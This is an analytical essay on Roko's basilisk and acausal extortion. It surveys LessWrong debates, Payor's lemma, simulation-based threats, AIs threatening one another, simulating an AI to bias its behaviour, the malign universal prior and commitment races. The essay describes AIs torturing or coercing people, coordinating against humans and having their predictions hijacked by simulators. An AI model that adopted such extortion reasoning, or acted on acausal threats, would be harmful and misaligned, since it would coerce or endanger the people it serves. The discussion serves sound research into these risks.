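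An extorting AI, unlike Pascal's God, would punish people only to influence what they do, and it can't influence them if they don't know what it wants. A target who doesn't know what it wants has no reason to think that complying would make her safer, and the AI has no reason to threaten her.

A critic could correctly object that being unable to tell which of the rival threats is more probable does not make them equally probable. A person who thinks about it for long enough will usually lean one way, and if the punishment is severe enough, even a slight lean changes what she should do. But her lean should count only as far as it reflects evidence about future AIs, and it reflects very little if a different blog post would have reversed it.

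### The 2026 exchange on LessWrong

Horosphere, a LessWrong user, thinks people can do better than this. Horosphere had asked the site for one clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion, more persuasive than the usual reasons for refusing Pascal's mugger, a stranger who asks for a small payment and backs the request with an astronomically large promise or threat. Several people answered that rival threats would cancel out. In April 2026 horosphere published a long post arguing that none of the answers, including this one, was decisive.

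Horosphere mainly argues that the basilisk is a much narrower possibility than an arbitrary god. It would be a machine that people built on this planet, perhaps within a few decades, and many informed people already expect something of the kind. Its wishes are also partly predictable. Almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if an AI with that goal exists, so an AI would probably want to have been built. Horosphere compared this to predicting the play of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Nobody can predict its exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than its queen.

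On this view, the rivals are less likely than the original because an AI that punishes people for obeying another AI is more complicated than one that punishes people for not helping it. Fewer people have heard of the rivals, so fewer would respond to them.

Defenders of Pascal have similarly replied that only certain gods are "genuine options" worth considering. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has clearly defined a genuine option, and it seems irrational to dismiss a possibility for being unlikely when the stakes are high enough. That problem also affects horosphere's argument, because if a 1 per cent chance of torture is too serious to ignore, so is a slightly smaller chance of torture for helping.

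The original threat's fame is weaker evidence than horosphere suggests. Fame makes the threat more useful, since people can respond only to threats they know about. But a rival AI that wanted to punish people for giving in would look for those who had obeyed the famous threat, so it would benefit from that fame too.

The user who argued hardest for the rival-threats answer objected to the chess comparison because people have a good theory of chess and long experience of it, but have neither for superintelligences. Horosphere replied that the rules alone are enough to show that a queen is worth more than a pawn. That seems right about chess, but "it would want to exist" supports only premise 2. The conclusion that "it would punish people who didn't help" also requires premises 4 and 5, and a general preference for existing does not support either.

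The critic's other objection was more damaging. Horosphere kept referring to what "they", the future AIs, would want, and the critic asked who "they" were, since making one AI more likely makes another less likely. Horosphere answered that a slightly altered AI might regard itself as almost the same being. The critic said that an AI would then have no reason to threaten someone who can only alter it slightly. Horosphere replied that it might still care about tiny changes in its chance of controlling a whole universe. But an AI whose chance fell as a result would care just as much.

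All the rival AIs wish to exist, so that wish cannot break the tie between them. It can only distinguish a future with some superintelligence from a future with none. Horosphere needs the AIs to act together and make the same demand, roughly that somebody should build one of them.

Horosphere argued that timeless decision theory was partly an attempt to solve coordination problems, so it would be odd if AIs could compete acausally but not cooperate. AIs with no concern for humans might disagree about everything else, but they would all gain by exchanging human suffering for a better chance of existing. The critic doubted that they would be natural allies, since their values would probably differ from one another as much as from ours. The critic also guessed, without being sure, that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group. If attempts to give an AI human values sometimes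 succeed and the failures produce widely varying values, no other group need be as large.

Even a united group would gain little from most individuals' help. If superintelligence is coming anyway, as horosphere expects, one person's help mainly affects which AI comes first or when it arrives. The group doesn't care which of its members exists. It might want superintelligence to arrive sooner, but then punishing one person would have to move the date by enough to matter.

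Horosphere concluded that it would be rational for someone who had already thought deeply about the basilisk to help speed up AI. Readers voted the post down to −8 points, as shown in the list of later posts that link to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. The low score doesn't refute the argument, and horosphere was right that LessWrong users agree that the threat fails but don't agree on why. Horosphere later wrote that a counterargument did not have to be a strict proof, only very powerful, and guessed that nobody had one.

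But a threat can fail for several reasons at once. Suppose there are five obstacles, each with a 70 per cent chance of being real. If they are independent, the chance that none is real is about 0.24 per cent. They are probably not fully independent, so the true figure would be higher. Horosphere could reply that 0.24 per cent is still too much when the punishment is torture. That is true only if helping would lower the risk, and horosphere's argument does not establish this.

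One of the more useful answers suggested writing a computer program for an agent that reasons its way into being blackmailed from another possible world, then checking each step of its reasoning. Nobody in the exchange produced such a program.

### Acausal normalcy

In March 2023, Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, published a more optimistic account of what distant agents would do, called "acausal normalcy". He published it partly because he had heard that thinking about acausal trade was harming people's mental health.

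Critch expects agents that trade acausally to rely mainly on short proofs rather than on simulating each other. He was arguing against a familiar story in which a civilisation that cares about animals and another that cares about paperclips simulate each other. Eventually the first makes some paperclips and the second looks after some animals.

He also thinks it is a mistake to picture only two parties. An agent that can reason about one distant civilisation can reason about many. It would do better to produce something that most of them value than to make paperclips for one, since many could then reward it at once. The civilisations could also have norms, which each would have some influence over, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. Raemon, in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, compares humanity's position to that of a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and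 some not.

Critch expects many of these norms to concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He thinks "get my consent before entering my home" seems a more important rule than "copy this season's fashions" because the first concerns a boundary. Boundaries are also easy for very different minds to notice, so an agent thinking about such a rule can expect others to think of it too. A cosmic version would require distant civilisations to get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

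This is a suggestion more than an argument, and Critch said he was leaving the full case for later. One commenter found it plausible but saw little mathematics behind it. The commenter pointed out that human morality reflects human circumstances, and that most civilisations might, for some unknown reason, hate logarithmic spirals. There would then be a norm against spirals that nobody on Earth had considered.

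### Payor's lemma

Critch's claim that agents can reach agreement through short arguments is better supported. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents the code-reading programs described earlier, which cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will cooperate, and never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

Their method relied on Löb's theorem. James Payor found a simpler result that does a similar job:

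If ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

The symbol ⊢ means that a proof system proves what follows, □ means "it is provable that", and the arrow means "if … then". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) lets *x* stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". He reads □*x* → *x* as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. Under this reading, the lemma implies that a group will cooperate if its members cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy.

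The proof takes six lines:

| Line | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (a) *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | True of any statement | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| (b) □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | From (a), by the rules for □ | If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy |
| (c) □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | The assumption | If the group is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| (d) □*x* → *x* | From (b) and (c) | The group is trustworthy |
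| (e) □(□*x* → *x*) | The system has just proved (d) | The group is verifiably trustworthy |
| (f) *x* | From (c) and (e) | The group cooperates |

The members can resolve the apparent circle, in which each waits to be sure of the others, without simulating one another. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* puts a cooperation proof at about 6 lines by this route, and about 18 if Löb's theorem has to be proved first.

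The lemma has been proved, but its assumption is demanding. Line (c) has to be true of the agents, and they have to be able to prove it, which in the existing work means reading each other's code. The lemma does not show that distant civilisations or future AIs meet these conditions.

Real agents would also be uncertain about each other, so they would need a version that works with probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) derived one in a particular system of logic, but its author later described the framing as somewhat confused and asked readers not to take it literally. LessWrong's reference page *Payor’s Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the lemma as a way to get cooperation under uncertainty if this line of work succeeds.

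The lemma also holds whatever the group agrees on. *x* could stand for "every AI in the group respects the boundaries of weaker beings" or "every AI in the group joins in extorting them", and the proof is the same. If AIs can use short proofs to coordinate on Critch's norms, they can also use them to form horosphere's coalition. Any reason to expect the friendlier outcome has to come from what the AIs want and what they can do to each other.

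### Whether a norm would stop extortion

There is some reason to expect a norm against extortion. Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than if nobody had made it, so a population where extortion is common wastes a great deal. Most members could also be victims of somebody stronger. One LessWrong user argued that "cooperate to stop people from harming others for leverage" is simple enough for very different agents to settle on, whereas the reasons for wanting an exception are specific to each agent.

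Horosphere gave an example of how such a norm might work. Suppose an AI that tortures humans risks a conflict with a more humane AI elsewhere in the universe, and expects to lose a millionth of all it could ever control. Torture is then worthwhile only if the policy raises the AI's chance of existing by more than a millionth of what it would otherwise be. Horosphere thought the policy very plausibly could do this, and that a millionth was probably a vast overestimate of the loss. Nobody knows the size of the loss or of the increase. The two AIs might also be too far apart ever to meet, in which case the humane one could only withhold acausal trade.

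A strong minority might ignore that penalty. An AI that needs nothing from distant civilisations loses nothing when they refuse to trade with it. The stronger an agent is, the less it gains from a general norm, although even a very powerful AI may be unsure whether something stronger exists. Another commenter pointed out that misaligned AIs may make up most of the population, because many civilisations may have built them by accident.

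Humans might also fall outside the norm's protection. Horosphere worried that AIs would extend it only to beings able to take part in the reasoning, and that humans cannot. People treat animals in much this way, keeping promises to one another while eating pigs, and don't usually feel that this is inconsistent. Critch himself wrote that such norms are probably not compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey automatically, and that they do not solve the problem of making AI safe.

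So Critch's account gives a reason to expect less extortion among distant agents, but it is a poor guarantee for any particular human. The argument from ignorance is more reassuring for her, because even if a few powerful AIs do ignore the norm, she still doesn't know which of them will exist or what they would want her to do.

That protection weakens as the future becomes easier to predict. If one project were clearly going to build the first superintelligence, and people knew a good deal about the goals its designers were giving it, a threat from that AI would be much more likely than a threat from any rival. The protection would be weaker still against a threatener that could tell people what it wanted.

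## Versions that change the threatener or the target

The defences so far depend on features of Roko's AI and its target. The AI is benevolent, so it has a reason not to torture anyone. The target is an ordinary human who cannot read a superintelligence's code and assumes she lives in the real world. Anyone who wants to rescue the argument can change one of these features, and a defence that relied on it may then fail.

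### An AI that only wants to exist

In many later versions, the AI pursues a goal that takes no account of human beings, such as making paperclips, instead of CEV, and it will achieve far more of that goal if somebody builds it. This changes premise 1 and arguably makes it more plausible, since many people who expect a superintelligence doubt that anyone will manage to give it human values. These versions also avoid the objection that a benevolent machine would not torture people.

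The earlier comparison between real punishment and bluffing shows how much the AI's benevolence matters. Suppose a target's compliance is worth 100 to the AI, half of all targets would comply with a real threat, and each punishment uses resources worth 1. An indifferent AI should then punish refusals if real punishment raises compliance by more than half a percentage point above what a bluff would achieve. A benevolent AI might also count the victim's suffering as a loss of 99, so it would need an increase of more than 50 points. That is impossible when only half of the targets would comply with a real threat.

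The LessWrong user who defended the basilisk in April 2026 suggested that an AI could reduce its losses further by punishing refusers in only a small, random share of the universes where it exists. But punishing them in one universe out of a thousand would make the threat a thousand times weaker, unless the punishment were also a thousand times worse.

The same user loosened premise 3. The AI might search the internet for people who had thought about the threat and defied it, but it might also simulate typical human minds in the same position without reconstructing particular people. That would be easier for the AI, but it also gives a refuser less to fear, because a typical mind that shares some of her thoughts is far from being her.

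Making the AI indifferent doesn't show that real punishment would work better than a bluff. The defender took the number of people deeply disturbed by the basilisk as a sign that the threat works on humans. But, as with Roko's donors, these people would be just as afraid if no future AI ever punished anyone.

Making the superintelligence indifferent rather than benevolent also makes compliance less likely. Roko's donors wanted a benevolent superintelligence anyway. Someone who believes an indifferent one is coming will probably expect it to kill her and everyone she knows, which gives her a strong reason to work against it.

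The indifferent AI has less to gain from an early start, too. For a benevolent AI, one day's delay means about 150,000 deaths. An AI that expects to make paperclips for a billion years loses roughly one part in 365 billion of its time. Punishment could still be worthwhile, because it might take an even smaller share of the AI's resources. But the AI would gain far more from being built instead of some other AI, and nobody knows how to direct their help to one unknown machine among many. The defence from rival threats is therefore at least as strong here as it was against Roko's version.

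### A target who may already be in a simulation

A person who expects to die before the AI arrives can object that a copy's suffering will not be hers, but not if she may already be the copy. Perhaps the AI exists, has recreated people from its past, and is watching one of them decide how to respond to Roko's argument. Punishment would then be an ordinary effect of her refusal, so she would have a reason to comply even if she followed CDT. This version strengthens premises 3 and 6 and no longer requires the target to accept an unusual decision theory.

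Stuart Armstrong described a case in which the AI makes the threat openly. An AI confined to a computer tells its keeper that it will create many copies of her, all in exactly her situation, and torture every copy that doesn't let it out. She can't tell whether she is one of them, but unlike a reader of Roko's argument, she doesn't have to guess whether the AI exists or what it wants.

The LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to produce the same fear without a message from an AI. The poster asks, roughly, "Should I do everything I can to create an observer who is asking this same question, and who will suffer horribly if the answer is no?" Anyone who answers no might be such an observer, created by somebody who answered yes.

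The poster compares two hypotheses. The first is that the world is as it appears, with about 7 billion people, one in 10,000 of whom has considered the question. The second is that people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers considering it. The poster applies the self-sampling assumption, a rule from the philosopher Nick Bostrom under which a person reasons as if she were randomly selected from all the observers who exist. The chance that a randomly selected observer is considering the question is 0.0001 under the first hypothesis and about 1 under the second. Finding oneself considering the question therefore raises the odds of the second hypothesis by a factor of about 10,000.

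The poster called this very clear evidence but did not say how probable the simulation hypothesis was to begin with, and the result depends heavily on that:

| Probability before the evidence | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 2 |

There are good reasons to give the second hypothesis a low starting probability. It requires a civilisation that can create enormous numbers of conscious observers and has used this ability mainly to make them think about one obscure question. If the starting probability is 1 in 100 million, the final probability is 1 in 10,000, a twentieth of Roko's 1 in 500. That could still alarm someone who fears a punishment more than 10,000 times as bad as complying.

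The factor of 10,000 depends on which observers the calculation counts. If the person treats herself as randomly selected only from observers who are considering the question, the evidence has probability 1 on both hypotheses, so the factor is 1. After reading another post by Armstrong, the poster later had a similar doubt, that exactly one observer is *me* on either hypothesis, so perhaps the evidence doesn't favour simulation at all. The poster asked which way of thinking was correct, but the commenters moved on to other objections.

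A third rule, the self-indication assumption, gives a hypothesis weight in proportion to the number of observers it contains who are in the reasoner's situation. The ordinary world contains about 700,000 of them (one in 10,000 of 7 billion). If the simulated universe contained a quadrillion, its weight relative to the ordinary world would rise by a factor of about 1.4 billion, and a starting probability of one in 100 million would become about 93 per cent. Critics object that the rule favours any theory with enough observers, however little other evidence supports it. The same starting figure can lead to one in 100 million, one in 10,000 or 93 per cent, so the result depends mostly on the choice of rule, and philosophers disagree about which one to use.

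The target can't work out what to do from even the most alarming figure. The poster acknowledged that the reasoning would support any hypothesis on which most observers have thoughts like ours, including a universe full of simulated people who will be punished for answering yes. The evidence makes this possibility and the original threat more likely by the same factor. If the target already had a reason to think one more likely, the gap between their probabilities also grows, but the evidence doesn't give her such a reason.

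The poster did make an original suggestion about premise 5. When a commenter argued that no rational agent carries out a threat that brings it no benefit, the poster answered that a simulator might punish people because it suspects that it too is in a simulation and will suffer if it doesn't punish them. It would then have a causal reason to follow through, even though punishing its own victims influences nobody.

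Another commenter pointed out that a frightened simulator would mainly try to please whoever was simulating it, which probably has nothing to do with punishing people who died long ago. Fear would lead it to punish them only if every simulator in a long chain demanded that the next one punish. The commenter thought the fear was unfounded because such a chain would have to stop by the heat death of the universe. But the simulator at the top may not know that it is at the top, so it could still act on the fear. The better objection is that nobody has given a reason to expect any simulator in the chain to demand punishment.

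In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi recommends a different response to the possibility of being in a simulation. He thinks he is probably in one of some kind. Whenever he writes about simulations, he thinks it is probably a small one that contains little besides himself, since simulators would take a special interest in such moments. When he is on a beach, he puts the chance of being in a small one below 50 per cent. He thinks there is a decent chance that he will see a message in the sky thanking him for his work, and that his world will then end. Yet he wouldn't take a $100 bet that the message will appear, because the money would be worthless if he won. He makes nearly all his decisions as if his world were real, because they matter most if it is.

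Suppose a person has a million simulated versions for each real one, but the real one's choice affects a trillion times as much as a simulated one's. Her chance of being real is only about one in a million, but the real case still counts for a million times as much in her decision. This reply works well for someone who cares mainly about the world at large. It doesn't help someone who is afraid of pain, since torture hurts just as much in a simulation. Matolcsi admits that he has no really good answers for someone selfish, though he suspects that the ordinary idea of selfishness stops making sense when a person has many copies. For a selfish person, the uncertainty about how to count observers and the possibility of simulators with opposite demands are better reasons not to comply.

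### Threats between AIs

Yudkowsky's second obstacle was that no human knows enough about a superintelligence to tell a real threat from a bluff. A comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* accepts this but points out that it stops mattering once people have built advanced AIs, whether or not those AIs share human values. The AIs might then threaten one another, or receive threats from distant civilisations that they understand well. This changes premise 4, probably the weakest in Roko's argument after premise 5.

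Alice and Bob, who could read each other's code, were an example of this version. Suppose a target AI would give in to any real threat but would always recognise a bluff. A real commitment to punish then raises compliance from zero to 100 per cent, and the threatener never has to carry out the punishment. If the target would always refuse, the commitment doesn't raise compliance at all, and carrying out the threat would only hurt the threatener. When both sides are this transparent, whether a threat works depends almost entirely on the target's policy.

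A human gains nothing by learning to verify a threat, so she can ignore the subject. An AI may not be able to, because it needs detailed knowledge of other agents to trade with them, and the same knowledge would let it verify their threats. It could try not to examine the parts of another agent's code that deal with punishment, much as people are advised not to think about the basilisk. But a threatener might have a policy of punishing agents that avoid looking.

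People could be badly affected without being targets themselves. An AI that served human interests might hand over part of what it could have done for people to stop a distant agent from carrying out a threat. If it refused, the distant agent might carry out the threat, perhaps against simulated people whose suffering the AI cared about. (The later discussion of consequentialism covers threats that work by exploiting concern for others.)

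A sufficiently intelligent AI may well refuse to give in to threats, but no one has yet proved this in general, and the outcome may depend on which AI commits itself first, a problem discussed in the next section. An AI inclined to extort others does have one reason to hold back, because if it concludes that threats work on minds like its own, it has to expect other agents to threaten it.

The commenter thought that fully understanding the problem would require solving philosophical questions that humans probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. The commenter saw this as a reason to preserve and improve civilisation's "collective philosophical competence", so that people can make the right decisions when such strategies become possible. It doesn't give a frightened reader a reason to do anything about distant AIs today. Raemon agreed there were legitimate ways to improve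 people's understanding of acausal trade, but compared working on it while distressed to texting an ex at two in the morning.

### Simulating an AI to influence it

Humans might also use simulations to control an AI. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines "anthropic capture" as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. It credits the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though Rolf Nelson had proposed something similar on a mailing list in 2007. In *Value porosity*, the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, announced his draft paper on using acausal trade as a last resort if nobody could be confident of controlling an AI.

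Matolcsi gives a detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). In this version, humanity should later simulate many civilisations that are about to build AI, if it builds a friendly superintelligence. When a simulated AI takes over its world, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe if it leaves the humans alive and modifies itself so that it will never harm them. If it doesn't, it gets at most a computer to run on.

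An AI that has really taken over the Earth can't be sure it isn't one of the simulated ones. If it wants to make paperclips, sparing humanity means giving up one planet if its world is real and gaining ten if it is in the simulation. If *p* is its probability of being in the simulation, it should spare humanity when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 9 per cent.

Matolcsi intends this as an offer. A simulated AI that turns it down is no worse off than if the simulators had never created it. He rejects torturing disobedient AIs, mainly because it would be wrong, and adds that a clever AI might refuse to give in to such threats anyway.

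The AI researcher Nate Soares is sceptical, arguing that whether humanity succeeds may already be almost settled. If success requires 75 coin tosses to all come up heads, successful branches of reality make up only about one part in 38 sextillion. Even if they offered all their matter in exchange, they could hardly obtain a single star for the branches where humanity fails. Matolcsi doubts that the chance is so small, and thinks it would be larger still if one counted the branches from 200 years ago.

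The proposal also shares the basilisk's follow-through problem. People who have already built a friendly AI gain nothing for themselves by giving planets to simulated paperclip makers. Matolcsi hopes some of them will do it anyway, out of concern for people in less fortunate branches. He published his own intention to hand over planets partly so that a future AI could read it.

### The universal prior

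If humans could influence an AI this way, distant civilisations could use the same method on an AI that humans had built. The AI would only have to believe that simulators may control what it will see next, without deciding to give in to anyone. This version relies on the target's beliefs about its own situation instead of premise 4's link between two choices, and is meant to escape the defence that a rational agent refuses all blackmail.

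In the post on the Solomonoff prior, Matolcsi imagines a superintelligent Oracle that predicts the observable results of decisions as accurately as it can. Humans ask it whether their President will be satisfied in ten years if they go to war with some aliens, and whether she will be if they accept the aliens' unjust demands. By any ordinary calculation, war is the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that a situation like this occurs once in the real universe and perhaps millions of times in simulations that take little compute. It concludes that civilisations with values like the aliens' are more common than civilisations with values like ours, so simulators are more likely to favour the aliens and would show it a disappointed President if it had recommended war. It therefore predicts that giving in will satisfy her, and the real humans surrender territory because of simulations that somebody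 else may have run.

The researcher Paul Christiano first made this kind of argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The method considers every computer program that prints the data seen so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. To predict what comes after 0101, it compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011. The weights are called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. No computer can do the full calculation, but the method is a standard model of an ideal reasoner that prefers simple explanations.

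A program's weight depends on its length, not its running time, so a program that simulates an entire universe can count as simple. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) considers programs that predict what a person will type next. One might simulate the person, another the Earth, and another the whole universe. A fourth might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. If the fourth were 10 bits shorter than the best direct program, it would have about a thousand times the weight.

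Xu guesses that it might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify a universe that produces intelligent life. An important decision might rest on a million bytes of observations, so such a universe could be a small part of any program that explains them. Its inhabitants could work out that their behaviour affects predictions elsewhere. They would predict accurately until they gained influence, then give a false prediction when an important decision depended on it.

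A program that predicts well and later turns hostile might seem longer, and so less probable, than one that simply predicts well. Xu replies that nobody has to write the betrayal into the program, because the inhabitants will think of it themselves. Another objection is that universes with different values would cancel each other out. Xu says that one very simple universe might have most of the influence, or that a hundred equally influential ones might each act with a probability of 1 per cent, which would give each a chance to act without wasting effort competing with the others.

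In comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano describes the scheme from the simulators' side. A very old civilisation discovers that its physics matches an unusually simple program, and suspects that it exists only as part of somebody's prediction. It spends a tiny part of its resources trying to influence that prediction and never learns whether it succeeded. His critic replied that the civilisation couldn't know which of its actions affected the program's output. Even if it knew almost everything else about a simple machine, there might be 3^80 (about 10^38) possible output rules, and intelligence would not help it choose between them. Christiano answered that it could try many of the controllable rules at once, and that a program that outputs the data from one particular camera on Earth would have to be just as peculiar. They did not reach agreement.

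Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Wyeth, a former sceptic, came to take the argument more seriously. Wyeth had thought that if ideal reasoning assigned a high probability to being in a simulation, people should too. But Solomonoff induction does not account for any real predictor being a physical object inside the world it predicts. Its data could have come from inside a star, so specifying that they come from a decision maker on an inhabited planet takes a longer description. A hypothesis about simulators who are interested only in decision makers already supplies much of that description. Wyeth compares this to a person arguing that, because a conscious being is so much less likely than a rock, a conscious creator must have wanted her to exist.

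Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's calculation for a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of a planet. Each simulation takes about as long to describe as the real planet, so together they vastly outweigh it. The simulators can also stop each one shortly after interfering and start again from an untouched copy, so a long record of normal events doesn't count against being in a simulation. Dai has to assume that civilisations which reach our stage are fairly likely to go on to run such simulations.

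Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and contain a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they will never visit, and may have to coordinate with others who have the same idea. The predictor on our side must be able to infer what they want. Important moments also become rarer over time relative to ordinary ones, so a predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering, though this could take many years.

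One of Wyeth's commenters blamed bad decision theory. The simulators will interfere only if the target would act on it, so a target that follows a logical decision theory can refuse, just as it would refuse a blackmailer. Another commenter objected that an agent has to use its beliefs to decide anything, including whether to refuse. If its model of the world predicts that every disobedient act ends in disaster, the agent simply expects that outcome and doesn't experience it as a threat from outside.

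The objection seems right about the Oracle, which has no policy on blackmail and only makes predictions. Matolcsi's remedy is to ask it which choice is best when each possibility counts in proportion to how much depends on it. Humans need that answer, not a prediction of which choice will probably look good afterwards. Far more depends on the decision if the war is real, so the new question removes most of the simulators' influence over people who care about the wider world, even if the Oracle remains almost certain that it is in a simulation.

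The bluffing problem also arises here. A perfect Solomonoff inductor would give weight to simulations that somebody actually runs. A real AI could only guess whether anybody runs them, and if its guess would be the same either way, distant simulators have no reason to run them. One participant in the discussion of *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* pointed out that the simulators, in turn, must understand the prior well enough to control it, using much less computing power than running it would take. Another thought such gaps in computing power were common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

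The danger may extend beyond Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run. A reviewer of Xu's post argued that it threatens any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations rather than the world in general, and can reason about what other universes are likely to contain. A commenter replied that no argument about the cosmos would persuade him to stab a relative, because people give more weight to what is in front of them than to abstract speculation. The reviewer pointed out that people have done equally strange things because they believed a god would send them to heaven or hell.

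### Which defences survive

People have worked out these versions to very different degrees. Influence through the universal prior has been the most thoroughly debated, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists posts about it from 2018 to 2025. The simulation version has an explicit calculation, although its author came to doubt a central step. The indifferent AI version has been defended at length, but the main gap in the argument remains. Extortion between AIs is a serious worry with a clear mechanism, but nobody has shown that capable AIs would give in.

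Other versions are little more than fears. One LessWrong user imagined an alien that uses an obedient superintelligence to simulate people on Earth and torture those who don't do what the alien wants. The user reasoned that humans can't model a superintelligence but might be able to model an alien. When others objected that nobody knows what any alien wants, the user replied that this didn't matter, because rival aliens would punish people whatever they did. But if people will be punished whatever they do, the threat can't influence them, so the alien has no motive to make it.

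The table shows how well each defence holds up against each version.

| Version | Punishing gains nothing | Target knows too little | Target refuses | Rival threats cancel | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AI | Holds | Holds | Holds if the AI can predict her | Holds | Argued at length, with a gap at premise 5 |
| Target in a simulation | Weaker if simulators fear their own simulators | Mostly holds | Weaker, since she may already be in its power | Holds | Argued with numbers, on a disputed way of counting |
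| Two advanced AIs | Fails if they can verify threats | Fails | Main defence, but unproved | Uncertain | Clear mechanism, mostly feared |
| Influence through an AI's beliefs | Holds if the AI can only guess | Uncertain | Disputed | Disputed | Argued in detail |
| Alien with an obedient AI | Holds | Holds | Holds if the alien can predict her | Holds | Only feared |

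## Proposals for making agents resistant to extortion

Refusing all blackmail works if the threatener has to treat the target's policy as fixed. But threatening works if the target is the one who has to do this, so each has a reason to commit to a policy before the other does.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that racing to make commitments can end badly for everyone. He considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their present options, regardless of how those options came about. (He calls them "consequentialists", in a narrower sense than moral philosophers use.) Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

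In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can prevent a crash. Bob can likewise beat Alice if, before she decides, he commits to punishing a refusal, and she can beat him by first committing never to pay. But if both commit before learning about the other, she loses 50 and he loses 10, the worst result for each.

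Bob's commitment counts as first if Alice reads it in his code before she decides, even though he lives after her. Roko's AI would gain little this way, because people in 2010 could not see what it had committed itself to.

Among agents that can read each other, an early commitment is likely to be poorly informed. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

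Suppose two AIs could each gain at most 10. The first can take 5 without reducing the second's gain, but every further unit it takes reduces the second's gain by 2. Nash's rule gives the first AI 5 and the second 10, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them about 6.7 each. If each has adopted the rule that favours it, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war when they meet. Both would have done better to wait and learn more, but each had a reason not to.

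People seldom ruin themselves this way, and Kokotajlo considers whether AIs would be equally sensible. He notes that an AI can make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, and that other AIs may find such a commitment easier to verify. He presents all this tentatively. He also recalls resolving to follow updateless choice from then on when he first heard of it, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

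One proposal is a compulsory delay, in which each party announces a commitment, waits, and then decides whether to make it binding given what the others have announced. This might prevent some accidental clashes between commitments, but the parties could race to make their final decisions first instead. It also requires a system that every party has joined, and agents who never meet have no such system.

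### Refusing part of the time

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent get caught in such races. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the proposer demanded $6 and Yudkowsky thought $5 each was fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would then expect slightly less than $5 (5/6 × $6), which is slightly worse than asking for the fair amount.

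The same rule covers any demand above the fair share. The responder agrees with a probability just below the fair share divided by the demand:

| Demand | Chance of agreement (just under) | Demander expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | 98% | $5.00 | $4.80 |
| $6.00 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $9.00 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Committing to the demand earlier doesn't change these figures, so the proposer gains nothing by rushing to commit. *Ultimatum Game*, an article on how followers of logical decision theories might play, explains that if the responder refused everything below $5, two players whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would always get nothing. Under the graded rule, a difference of 10 cents ruins only about one deal in fifty, which would have spared Kokotajlo's two AIs most of their war.

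A proposer can use the rule too. *Ultimatum Game* suggests that if a responder insists on $9, the proposer could offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, so that the responder gets only $4.50 on average.

The rule wastes some of the money. When one side demands $6, the players get nothing in a sixth of cases, so their expected total is $8.33 instead of $10. Nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of choice. Wei Dai wrote that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 with little progress. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution even in theory, and he did not know how to extend the reasoning beyond the single game.

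Its biggest weakness is that it makes a high demand unprofitable only if the demander expects to meet it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each can verify the other's action only after a delay, they may both have locked in the demand before either finds out. A demander that sticks to 60 per cent in that position made a reasonable bet about whom it would meet, even though the bet failed.

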